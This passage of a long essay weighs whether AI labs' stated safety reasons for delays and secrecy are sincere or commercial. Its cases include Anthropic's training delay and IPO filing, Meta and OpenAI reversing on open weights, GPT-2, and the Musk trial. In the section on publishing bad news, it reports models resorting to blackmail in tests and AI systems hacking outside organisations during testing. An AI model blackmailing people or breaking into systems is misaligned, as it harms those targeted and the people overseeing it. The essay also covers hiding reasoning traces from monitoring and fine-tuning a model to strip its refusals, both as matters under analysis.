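The estimate could be too low. A rival might launch a better model during the six weeks and keep the customers it wins. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also uses its models to do AI research, so delaying one model slows work on the next. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's work as much as METR believes, the slower research could cost the company more than the lost sales.

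The estimate could also be too high. It counts revenue, some of which Anthropic would have spent on computing to serve the extra customers. Amodei expects smaller experiments to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If they make up two weeks, the cost at a 10 percent lift falls to about $0.5 billion.

Anthropic can also use the chips for other work. It has committed to spend $69.8 billion within 12 months, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, or about $8 billion every six weeks. If a large share of that capacity had sat idle, the delay would have been far more expensive than estimated. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company will need even more computing than it has ordered, so it probably had customers or experiments waiting for the chips.

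Shareholders may have gained many times what the delay cost Anthropic in revenue. Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, so that money was already secure. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 percent. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, which implies roughly 13 billion shares, so the rise added about $190 billion to their value. If the announcement caused even a hundredth of that rise, shareholders gained more than twice the estimated loss of revenue.

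Nobody knows how much of the rise it caused. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, notes that the shares joined a major MSCI stock index at the close of trading that day, which forces funds that track the index to buy them. It also mentions the view that regulators may treat a cautious company better, but calls this interpretation, not proof. Anthropic couldn't have counted on such a jump, since investors often sell when a company delays its next product. But some insiders had a reason to care about the price, because a restriction on selling up to 303 million shares was due to end on December 15.

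A delay could also improve Anthropic's reputation with AI safety researchers. Nolan reports that several prominent researchers had broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. A delay might reassure employees who shared some of these concerns, and losing those employees could cost Anthropic more than $0.8 billion.

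The delay is therefore modest evidence for the safety explanation. It may have cost Anthropic little on balance, or even benefited it, but an insincere lab could have got much of the same credit by giving a speech and continuing to train. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's share-sale prospectus had treated pacing as something the whole industry would have to do together, so the company also did more than it had led investors to expect.

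Other steps required smaller sacrifices. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving its successors, whereas Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A law would also bind competitors, so a sincere lab might reasonably accept a longer wait under a law than on its own. But 14 days is short enough that an insincere lab might accept it too.

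Holding back a finished model costs more, because the lab has already paid to build it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei described "costly delays" in launching models. According to Rojas, Anthropic was waiting for better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse attempts. These delays may be better evidence of a safety motive than the postponed training run, depending on how long the models were otherwise ready to sell.

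Amodei has also committed himself, though loosely. On the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic decides what is necessary, so it would be hard to prove that it had broken this promise. His later statement that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January is easier to check. If Anthropic starts training in January, it could publish the security and alignment standards it wanted to meet and explain how it met them. If it waits longer while a rival launches a better model, the delay will cost it more and be stronger evidence of its motives.

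### Promises that labs withdrew or did not keep

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was more specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

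Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research at the frontier. A sincere lab could believe this, but a lab that wanted to keep up with its rivals would also find it convenient, and would be most likely to drop the promise as its models approached the point where keeping it would be expensive. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise, so something else must have changed. Since then, the models had become more dangerous and much more valuable, and Anthropic had gained more competitors.

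The change makes the promise weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives in 2023, since a company that can withdraw a commitment when it begins to hurt is not strongly bound by it. The old policy might have required the November delay, but under the new one Anthropic chose it. The delay is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's managers wanted at the time, but a poorer guide to what they will do next time.

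*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also accuses Anthropic of abandoning an informal promise. It claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Beginning with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Anthropic released models that it described as among the most capable available. An impression is easier to deny than a written policy, and listeners may have heard a firmer promise than the leaders meant to make. But if the accusation is right, Anthropic stopped paying the installment cost that had impressed CSET's researchers.

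In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The team's two leaders left that month. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

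In OpenAI's defense, the four years had not ended, and the promise covered the whole problem, not just this team. But OpenAI didn't publish how much computing it was spending on the problem, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise. The announcement had already helped it recruit researchers who cared about safety. Even an insincere lab might make a promise that brings immediate benefits and that outsiders can't verify, so the promise was almost no evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's failure to provide the computing is evidence against a strong safety motive, though a shortage of chips could have contributed.

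In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act as it does by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. Forced choices are weak evidence of motive, so it helps to check whether a lab had a real alternative before crediting it for restraint or blaming it for a lapse.

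### Publishing bad news

Publishing an embarrassing test result can be evidence of a safety motive because, like delaying a product, it hurts the lab. Mowshowitz finds that the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, often contain material that is embarrassing for the labs or very alarming. A lab that used danger only as an excuse for secrecy would have little reason to include it. He also worries that a lab could easily meet a legal requirement with a report that revealed nothing important.

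A lab can reduce the harm to its reputation from an unflattering safety result by testing other companies' models too. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time in one version of a test. The following month it published a study that put models from several companies in a similar situation. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The second study was useful to anyone worried about AI agents, but it also made Claude look less unusual. Anthropic had already taken the bad press for the first result without knowing how much the comparison would help.

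*The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release broadly. Bad results in a system card can't reduce sales of a model that customers can't buy, but they can still worry customers and regulators about the company's other products.

A lab loses much less by disclosing news that is likely to come out anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Its staff had discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs. KTVU reports that in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May.

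Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of openness than Google's, because there was no public sign that a newspaper was about to break the story. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had begun its review before OpenAI's incident, when fewer people were asking whether other labs had similar problems. It is also weaker because the three organisations might have found the intrusions themselves. Google's four months of silence fit a wish to avoid embarrassment, though it could also have been investigating or waiting for the companies to fix their systems. Those fixes should not have taken four months, because Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and credentials in a public repository in the other two, and these can be changed quickly.

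### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

People often cite Anthropic's dispute with the American military as proof that it puts principle before profit. The company clashed with the Pentagon over military-use agreements earlier in 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic wanted to keep its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The government responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, and its sales to defence contractors.

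Refusing was costly for Anthropic, although the publicity also brought Claude new consumer users. The dispute is some evidence that Anthropic's managers will give up money for other things they care about, including preventing misuse. But it is weaker evidence about their motives for secrecy, because it concerned how a customer may use a model, and Anthropic was open about the uses it objected to. A company could refuse to help with surveillance on principle and still keep its training data secret for fear of copyright suits. The dispute would be better evidence about secrecy if Anthropic had turned down a high price from the Pentagon for something it says is too dangerous to release, such as a copy of Claude's weights without safeguards.

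## Whether safety reasons follow profits

Few labs face a choice as stark as Anthropic's over its Pentagon contract, but outsiders can apply the profit test to any lab. They can track whether its safety reasons change over time with the danger or with the lab's commercial position.

Danger and commercial value usually rise together, so the useful cases are those in which safety and commercial interests favor different decisions about secrecy. For example, a lab may gain a commercial reason to publish just as its models are becoming more dangerous, or a rival may release an equally capable model, so that keeping the lab's own model secret no longer protects anyone.

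### Meta's reversal

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer because more people could inspect them, and because governments and large institutions would have the computing power to keep misusers in check. He also openly acknowledged that Meta didn't rely on selling access to its models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's (Fortune, 2025). But he also said in 2024 that a big change in what the models could do might make open release unsafe.

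| Date | What Meta did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Released Llama 3.1 with open weights | Open models are safer, and selling access isn't Meta's business |
| July 2025 | Said it would be careful about what it released openly | New safety concerns; to investors, also the risk of helping competitors |
| April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model | None in the launch announcement |
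| August 2026 | Released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, with open weights | Wide access prevents a dangerous concentration of power and helps America lead |
| October 2026 | Released Muse Spark Open, a much larger open-weight model | Much the same |

The second row comes from two statements Zuckerberg made on the same day. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. On a call with investors, which Meta (2025) transcribed, an analyst asked how his thinking about open models had changed as Meta sought greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg said it hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never opened everything. He then said some models were getting too big for most people to use, so sharing them might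 be "primarily helping competitors", and he mentioned safety only after that.

The analyst had asked about returns, so Zuckerberg naturally started with business. But his public letter didn't mention competitors. At the time, a columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the sentence about care a statement about safety that also mattered for the business.

Meta's models had not become much more dangerous by then. Llama 4, its latest, trailed the leading models, and Meta had already published the weights of two versions. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, but slowly. Meta's spending had changed far more. It was hiring researchers on very large pay packages, and one analyst on the call thought its capital spending might pass $100 billion the following year. In Zuckerberg's defence, he was writing about future models, and he had stated his condition in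 2024, when openness suited Meta.

Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, was the first model from Meta's rebuilt research group. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026), Bloomberg had reported in December that Meta planned to keep future models closed. Two days before the launch, sources told Axios that Meta would eventually open versions of its new models, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and ensure that the open versions added no new level of safety risk. The sources therefore gave both commercial and safety motives.

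Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gave neither a safety reason nor a commercial one for withholding the model's weights. Meta said it would offer the model to selected partners and hoped to open later versions. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models its rivals sold. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for the model as deployed within Meta's own assistant, which leaves open whether the company thought the weights too dangerous to publish. The Next Web (2026) read the decision as an attempt to keep design improvements from rivals while Meta was catching up. That is a guess about motive, but Meta had warned of safety concerns nine months earlier, and if it believed they applied to Muse Spark, they would have been an obvious reason to give.

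Meta then became more open as its models became more dangerous. On July 9, 2026, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the "high risk" threshold of its safety framework before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model hacked another company at the start of August. Within days, Meta announced Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

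In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however much they "rationalize" this as responsibility. He said that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which is an organisational reason. If fear of misuse had caused the pause, one would expect him to explain why open release had since become safer.

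He did announce one new safeguard, under which Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. In October, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training because outsiders can modify open models, and that the model had met its release criteria.

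Meta also had commercial reasons to reopen. A free model can win developers away from companies that charge, and Zuckerberg used the essay to ask for looser American rules on training data, which he said held back the country's open models. Less than two weeks earlier, Ortutay (2026) had reported in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* how much pressure Meta's finances were under. But profit doesn't explain everything either. By August Meta was offering partners paid access and planned to charge users for extra computing. It therefore had more to lose by giving models away than in 2024, and should have stayed closed if its openness depended only on sales.

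Meta's stated caution was greatest when its models were behind, and eased after its own tests had found more danger. That is close to the opposite of what we would expect if safety were the motive. The best reply is that releasing one more open model had become less harmful, because Chinese companies were already giving strong ones away. Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most powerful open-weight model from an American company. If a Chinese model would help an attacker just as much, Meta added little danger by publishing its own. Meta could test this by removing the safety training from Muse Spark Open and comparing its dangerous abilities with those of the best Chinese models, much as OpenAI did before its return to open weights.

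### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI changed in the other direction. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, it stopped publishing its main models after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. When OpenAI launched GPT-3 as a paid service in 2020, it said it was keeping the weights because sales would pay for its research, most people couldn't run such a large model, and it could cut off misuse of a model on its own servers. Zuckerberg gave nearly the same reasons five years later.

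By 2023 OpenAI's language was stronger. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that the company had been wrong to share so much and that open-sourcing powerful AI was "just not wise" (quoted in Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). If he meant this as a permanent rule, OpenAI broke it in August 2025 by publishing the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

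OpenAI faced new competition before it changed its policy on open models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Within two weeks Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed. OpenAI announced its plan for an open model at the end of March, and PYMNTS linked the plan to the growing popularity of Llama, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. After the announcement, OpenAI published its main evidence that release was safe.

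Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, described that evidence in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so the researchers asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They first trained it to stop refusing requests. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Then they compared the result with other models.

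Even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with open models already available, it may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it was not a substantial advance. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI ran the study on its own model and had already told developers to expect a release, so its researchers may have felt some pressure to find the model safe. An attacker with more time or better biological data might also get further than they did. But after release any laboratory can repeat the training and publish a worse result, so it would be hard for OpenAI to cheat without someone noticing. Altman also postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and said that OpenAI could not take weights back once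 they were out. A delay of a few weeks did OpenAI little harm, but it probably would not have happened if nobody there had cared what the tests found.

Competition seems to explain why OpenAI wanted an open model, while the tests explain why it felt able to release this one. The commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate because half of the safety case was a comparison with rivals. The more capable DeepSeek's free models were, the less harm OpenAI could do by adding another. Those models therefore gave OpenAI a commercial reason to publish and weakened its safety reason not to.

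The choice of model also suited OpenAI commercially. OpenAI said that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o4-mini, a model it was then selling, on its main tests of reasoning. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, which replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT. OpenAI had given away a model close to one it was about to replace and kept its stronger models closed, as a lab worried about misuse would also do.

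### Companies that hid the same things for other reasons

Outsiders can also compare labs that have the same commercial interest. If those that never mention danger hide the same things as those that do, the commercial interest is enough to explain the secrecy, though the safety reason may also be true.

Closed models provide one such comparison. Mistral became known for open weights, but in February 2024 it kept its strongest model, Mistral Large, closed and sold access to it, partly through Microsoft. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has offered its largest ones, such as Qwen2.5-Max, only as a paid cloud service. Both companies needed income from their best models, and neither justified its decision by claiming that release would be dangerous.

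Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, are a better test because labs have explained themselves in more detail. The traces are valuable because a rival can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation, and copy some of the original model's skill without paying to develop it.

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it hid these reasoning traces from users and showed them a summary written by the model instead. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it gave a safety argument for this. Researchers may be able to catch a model planning to deceive someone by reading its reasoning, but only if the model writes it freely. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning polite, the model might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Freely written reasoning may contain things a company would not want to show its customers, so OpenAI would leave it unpolished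 and keep it hidden.

OpenAI said it had weighed several factors in deciding to hide the reasoning traces, including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning. So it disclosed its commercial motive, but we don't know whether it would have hidden the traces without one.

Other companies' conduct suggests that the commercial motive alone would have led many labs to hide their models' reasoning. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Elon Musk said that the app obscured some of the model's thoughts so that others couldn't copy it. That May, Google replaced the raw reasoning in its developer tools with summaries, which it presented as a clearer format. Anthropic did raise safety when it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full in February 2025, warning that attackers might learn from it how to get round the safeguards. With Claude 4 in May, it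 began to summarise longer passages, but told developers who needed the raw text to ask its sales team. The offer doesn't refute the warning, because a lab worried about misuse might still sell to customers it had vetted, but it does show that Anthropic was willing to sell access to the raw reasoning.

In January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1 with its full reasoning visible, Sam Altman promised users a more detailed view of OpenAI's models' thinking and credited R1 for the change. In the same discussion Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, said the company would not show everything because competitors could use it for distillation. Nothing had made visible reasoning safer in those few days. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss with its raw reasoning visible and simply advised developers not to show it to their users. If exposure were the danger, the same advice would have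 been enough for o1, at least for developers. The clearest difference is that o1 was among the best models in the world when OpenAI hid its reasoning, and gpt-oss was not when it was released.

This doesn't make OpenAI's monitoring argument false. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's reasoning to look good, for the reason it had given in 2024, and AI safety researchers at several rival labs have since defended that reason. But the argument is a much stronger case for that choice than for hiding the reasoning.

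Labs even disagree about whether distillation is harmful, and the split roughly follows who gains from it. Anthropic has warned that copies of its models made this way may lack safeguards against misuse. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that some people "have tried to frame distillation as harmful", and defended the principle of learning from anything one can observe. Meta wanted its open models to catch up with Chinese ones, while Anthropic had the more valuable model to copy. Each position may still be sincere. People who think AI is very dangerous tend to join labs that keep their models closed, and people who think concentrated power is worse may prefer to work on open ones. Beliefs about safety would then match business models even if nobody had changed their beliefs for money.

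### GPT-2 and the expiry of a safety reason

Fear of misuse should stop being a reason for secrecy once the same capability is public. If anyone can download a model that writes equally convincing spam, a lab prevents no spam by hiding its own. A commercial reason may last longer, because the lab's model may still contain methods that rivals lack. So a lab's claim to fear misuse is more believable if it publishes soon after others catch up than if it goes on citing misuse for years.

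GPT-2 is the best recorded case for testing whether safety reasons follow profits. In February 2019 OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word on text from eight million web pages, and found that the model could continue a few lines of a news story for several plausible paragraphs. It announced the model and released a version about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version and the training data and code. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

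OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, called its decision an experiment and said it would review it in six months. Many researchers were unimpressed. Some thought the danger was exaggerated and said secrecy would only hinder academics. Newspapers, meanwhile, wrote about an AI too dangerous to release.

In March OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and gave research partners the full model to study misuse and detection. In August two computer science graduates from Brown University published a copy of the full-size model that they had trained themselves, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

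OpenAI released the full model in November. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but it also reported two findings that weighed against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the model's output, which OpenAI thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

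The order of events counts in OpenAI's favour. Its 2018 charter, written before it had investors, predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI gave its safety reason for withholding the model before it created its for-profit arm. It dropped that reason after investors had arrived, when a company using danger as a cover would have had more reason to keep it. Once the August copy existed, releasing the full model could do little extra harm, and OpenAI released it within three months.

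On a sceptical reading, OpenAI had no product to protect when it withheld GPT-2, but it did have money to raise. Withholding the model brought far more attention than publishing it would have, a month before the for-profit arm opened. By November the model was also worth little, since anyone with $50,000 could make one like it. Publicity explains the announcement quite well, but it explains less well the months of research with outside partners, or why OpenAI published evidence that its critics could use. The commercial motive is clearer with GPT-3, because OpenAI then had something to sell and the first reason it gave for keeping the weights was financial.

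The expiry test should be easier to apply now because open models catch up with closed ones so quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, a lab that cites misuse as its reason for withholding a year-old model's weights is relying on a reason that expired about eight months ago.

The four-month gap between open and closed models is in general ability, and the gap in a particular dangerous ability may last longer. An open model can match a closed one at mathematics and still be much worse at virology, especially if its developer kept dangerous biology out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. A lab that cites such a gap as a reason for secrecy can show that it exists by testing open models on the dangerous task.

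Some safety reasons still apply after a rival catches up. An old model's weights might help people find attacks that also work on its successors, if the models are similar enough. Details of a safeguard stay sensitive for as long as the lab uses it. A lab may also not bother to prepare a model's weights for release if few people want them. Facts such as GPT-4's parameter count take no work to prepare and don't help attackers, so they are better for testing whether safety reasons follow profits.

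A lab can make its reason for secrecy testable by saying in advance when that reason would stop applying. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the November 2026 redactions partly by arguing that the details would help others go faster. That argument should no longer hold once other leading labs are known to use the same methods, and Anthropic could name the kind of published result that would lead it to release the redacted passages.

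## What labs say in private, in court and to investors

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions in public. The messages Anthropic's managers exchanged while deciding what to remove would be much better evidence of which of his two reasons mattered. People at labs also explain themselves to courts and investors, and giving a false reason there can have worse consequences than giving one in a press statement.

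People writing to a colleague usually want the colleague to act on the message, and a made-up reason makes that harder. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side's lawyers may have a document that contradicts the testimony. A company that sells shares to the public risks lawsuits if its prospectus misstates or omits something important. Under the US Securities Act, the buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

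All three kinds of statement can still mislead. People flatter, guess and show off in emails, and executives who expect a lawsuit may write with a judge in mind. Witnesses forget, and they answer only what the lawyers ask. Lawyers who draft a prospectus list almost everything that could go wrong, whether or not the managers worry about it, because investors are more likely to sue over a missing risk than an unnecessary warning.

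Lawsuits also let each side pick the quotations that suit it. Suppose that one email in 1,000 at a safety-minded lab gives competition as a reason for secrecy, and that five in 1,000 do at a purely commercial lab (both figures are invented). If someone drew one email at random and it mentioned competition, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2, which is fairly strong evidence for the commercial explanation. But lawyers search. If they go through 5,000 emails from the safety-minded lab, the chance that they find at least one is:

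1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3 percent

At the commercial lab the chance is practically 100 percent, so the ratio is almost 1. One damaging quotation from a large search is therefore very weak evidence. The number of such emails would be more useful, because the lawyers should find about 5 at the first lab and about 25 at the commercial lab.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. On January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever emailed three other founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, about Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* Sutskever summarised its argument that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as the founders got closer to building AI, it would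 "make sense to start being less open". He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, days after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission. The company argued that Musk had understood from the start that the mission did not require it to give away its most powerful technology. On this reading, the email is also evidence against the charge that OpenAI invented the danger to protect its sales, since Sutskever described the danger four years before the company had a commercial product.

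Critics point to the remark about recruitment. OpenAI told applicants and the public that it would be open, while its founders privately expected to stop and valued openness partly because it attracted researchers. If the founders would publish for practical advantage, they might also stop for that reason.

Both readings are fair. The email is good evidence that Sutskever believed the safety reason in 2016, because he had nothing to gain by pretending to three colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's later decisions. In 2023 Sutskever told an interviewer that competition was the more pressing reason for hiding GPT-4's details. Musk's one-word reply doesn't show how carefully he had considered the email.

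OpenAI also released an email from early 2018 in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, made a competitive argument for secrecy to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that continuing to do research in the open might make things worse and help Google "for free", since Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. This looks like a commercial motive, but the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought it dangerous for Google to develop advanced AI first. In May 2015 Altman had suggested to Musk that, if nobody could stop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. For people who believe that, keeping a secret from a rival is a safety measure, but the belief, like McCandlish's argument, would justify almost any secret.

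### What the Musk trial added

In his original complaint, Musk accused OpenAI of keeping GPT-4's design secret for commercial reasons. By the time the case reached a jury in Oakland on April 27, 2026, it was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. The trial therefore produced far more evidence about money and control than about secrecy.

*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, along with Brockman's diaries. It covered the ways OpenAI had considered paying for its computing, including a cryptocurrency. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Sutskever testified, as did former directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The board said at the time that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. That is a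 reason to check his statements carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular safety reason was false.

In a diary entry from November 2017, Brockman worried that if the founders declared their commitment to the non-profit and changed its form three months later, the declaration would have been a lie. Musk's side treated this as close to a confession. OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of picking out fragments, and published longer extracts to show that Brockman was writing during a dispute over Musk's demand for control. A diary is strong evidence of what its author was thinking that day, because it has no audience to deceive. But Brockman could have been writing down a temptation that he later rejected.

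OpenAI's lawyers also questioned Musk's motives, saying he had pushed for a for-profit company himself and left when he could not control it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, they said he had registered a company through his family office to serve as the for-profit version. Musk sued after founding a competitor, xAI, which tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index. This history helps explain which documents his lawyers chose to quote, but it doesn't change what OpenAI's documents prove.

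On May 18 the jury decided, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the non-profit, so the verdict doesn't support either side's account of OpenAI's motives. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor, but a late claim isn't necessarily one made in bad faith.

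### What Anthropic told investors

A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on its accuracy. Such a document is still more reliable than a press statement because of the threat of lawsuits.

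Its cover describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but outsiders have little power to make them do so, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. An independent trust can elect most of the board, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' own views therefore heavily influence what "Anthropic believes" about danger.

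In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" and notes that Anthropic tells investors it can't assure them it will achieve that purpose. He compares the purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which he thinks gave way to commercial pressure. Anthropic declined his request for comment, citing the rules that limit what companies say around a share sale. Those rules give labs another ordinary reason for silence, unrelated to danger or rivals.

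Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that government-backed hackers or its own employees might steal users' personal data, financial information, models and other intellectual property. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also described spies who might get jobs at the company under false names. Investors would lose money whoever stole the models, so a lab would include this warning whether it kept secrets for safety or commercial reasons.

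Anthropic also told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to spot abilities it ought to restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the passage). According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it said its guardrails and its trusted-access programs, which limit some abilities to approved users, are meant to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons. It gives the public the same reasons, whereas Zuckerberg mentioned competitors to investors and left them out of his public letter on the same day. Anthropic's consistency counts only slightly in its favour because, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* observes, the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. Talk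 of danger helps Anthropic sell, so a purely commercial company in its position would tell shareholders about the dangers too.

Anthropic's warnings about cost are more specific. It said it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after launch and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the Pentagon dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the government's supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the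 case.

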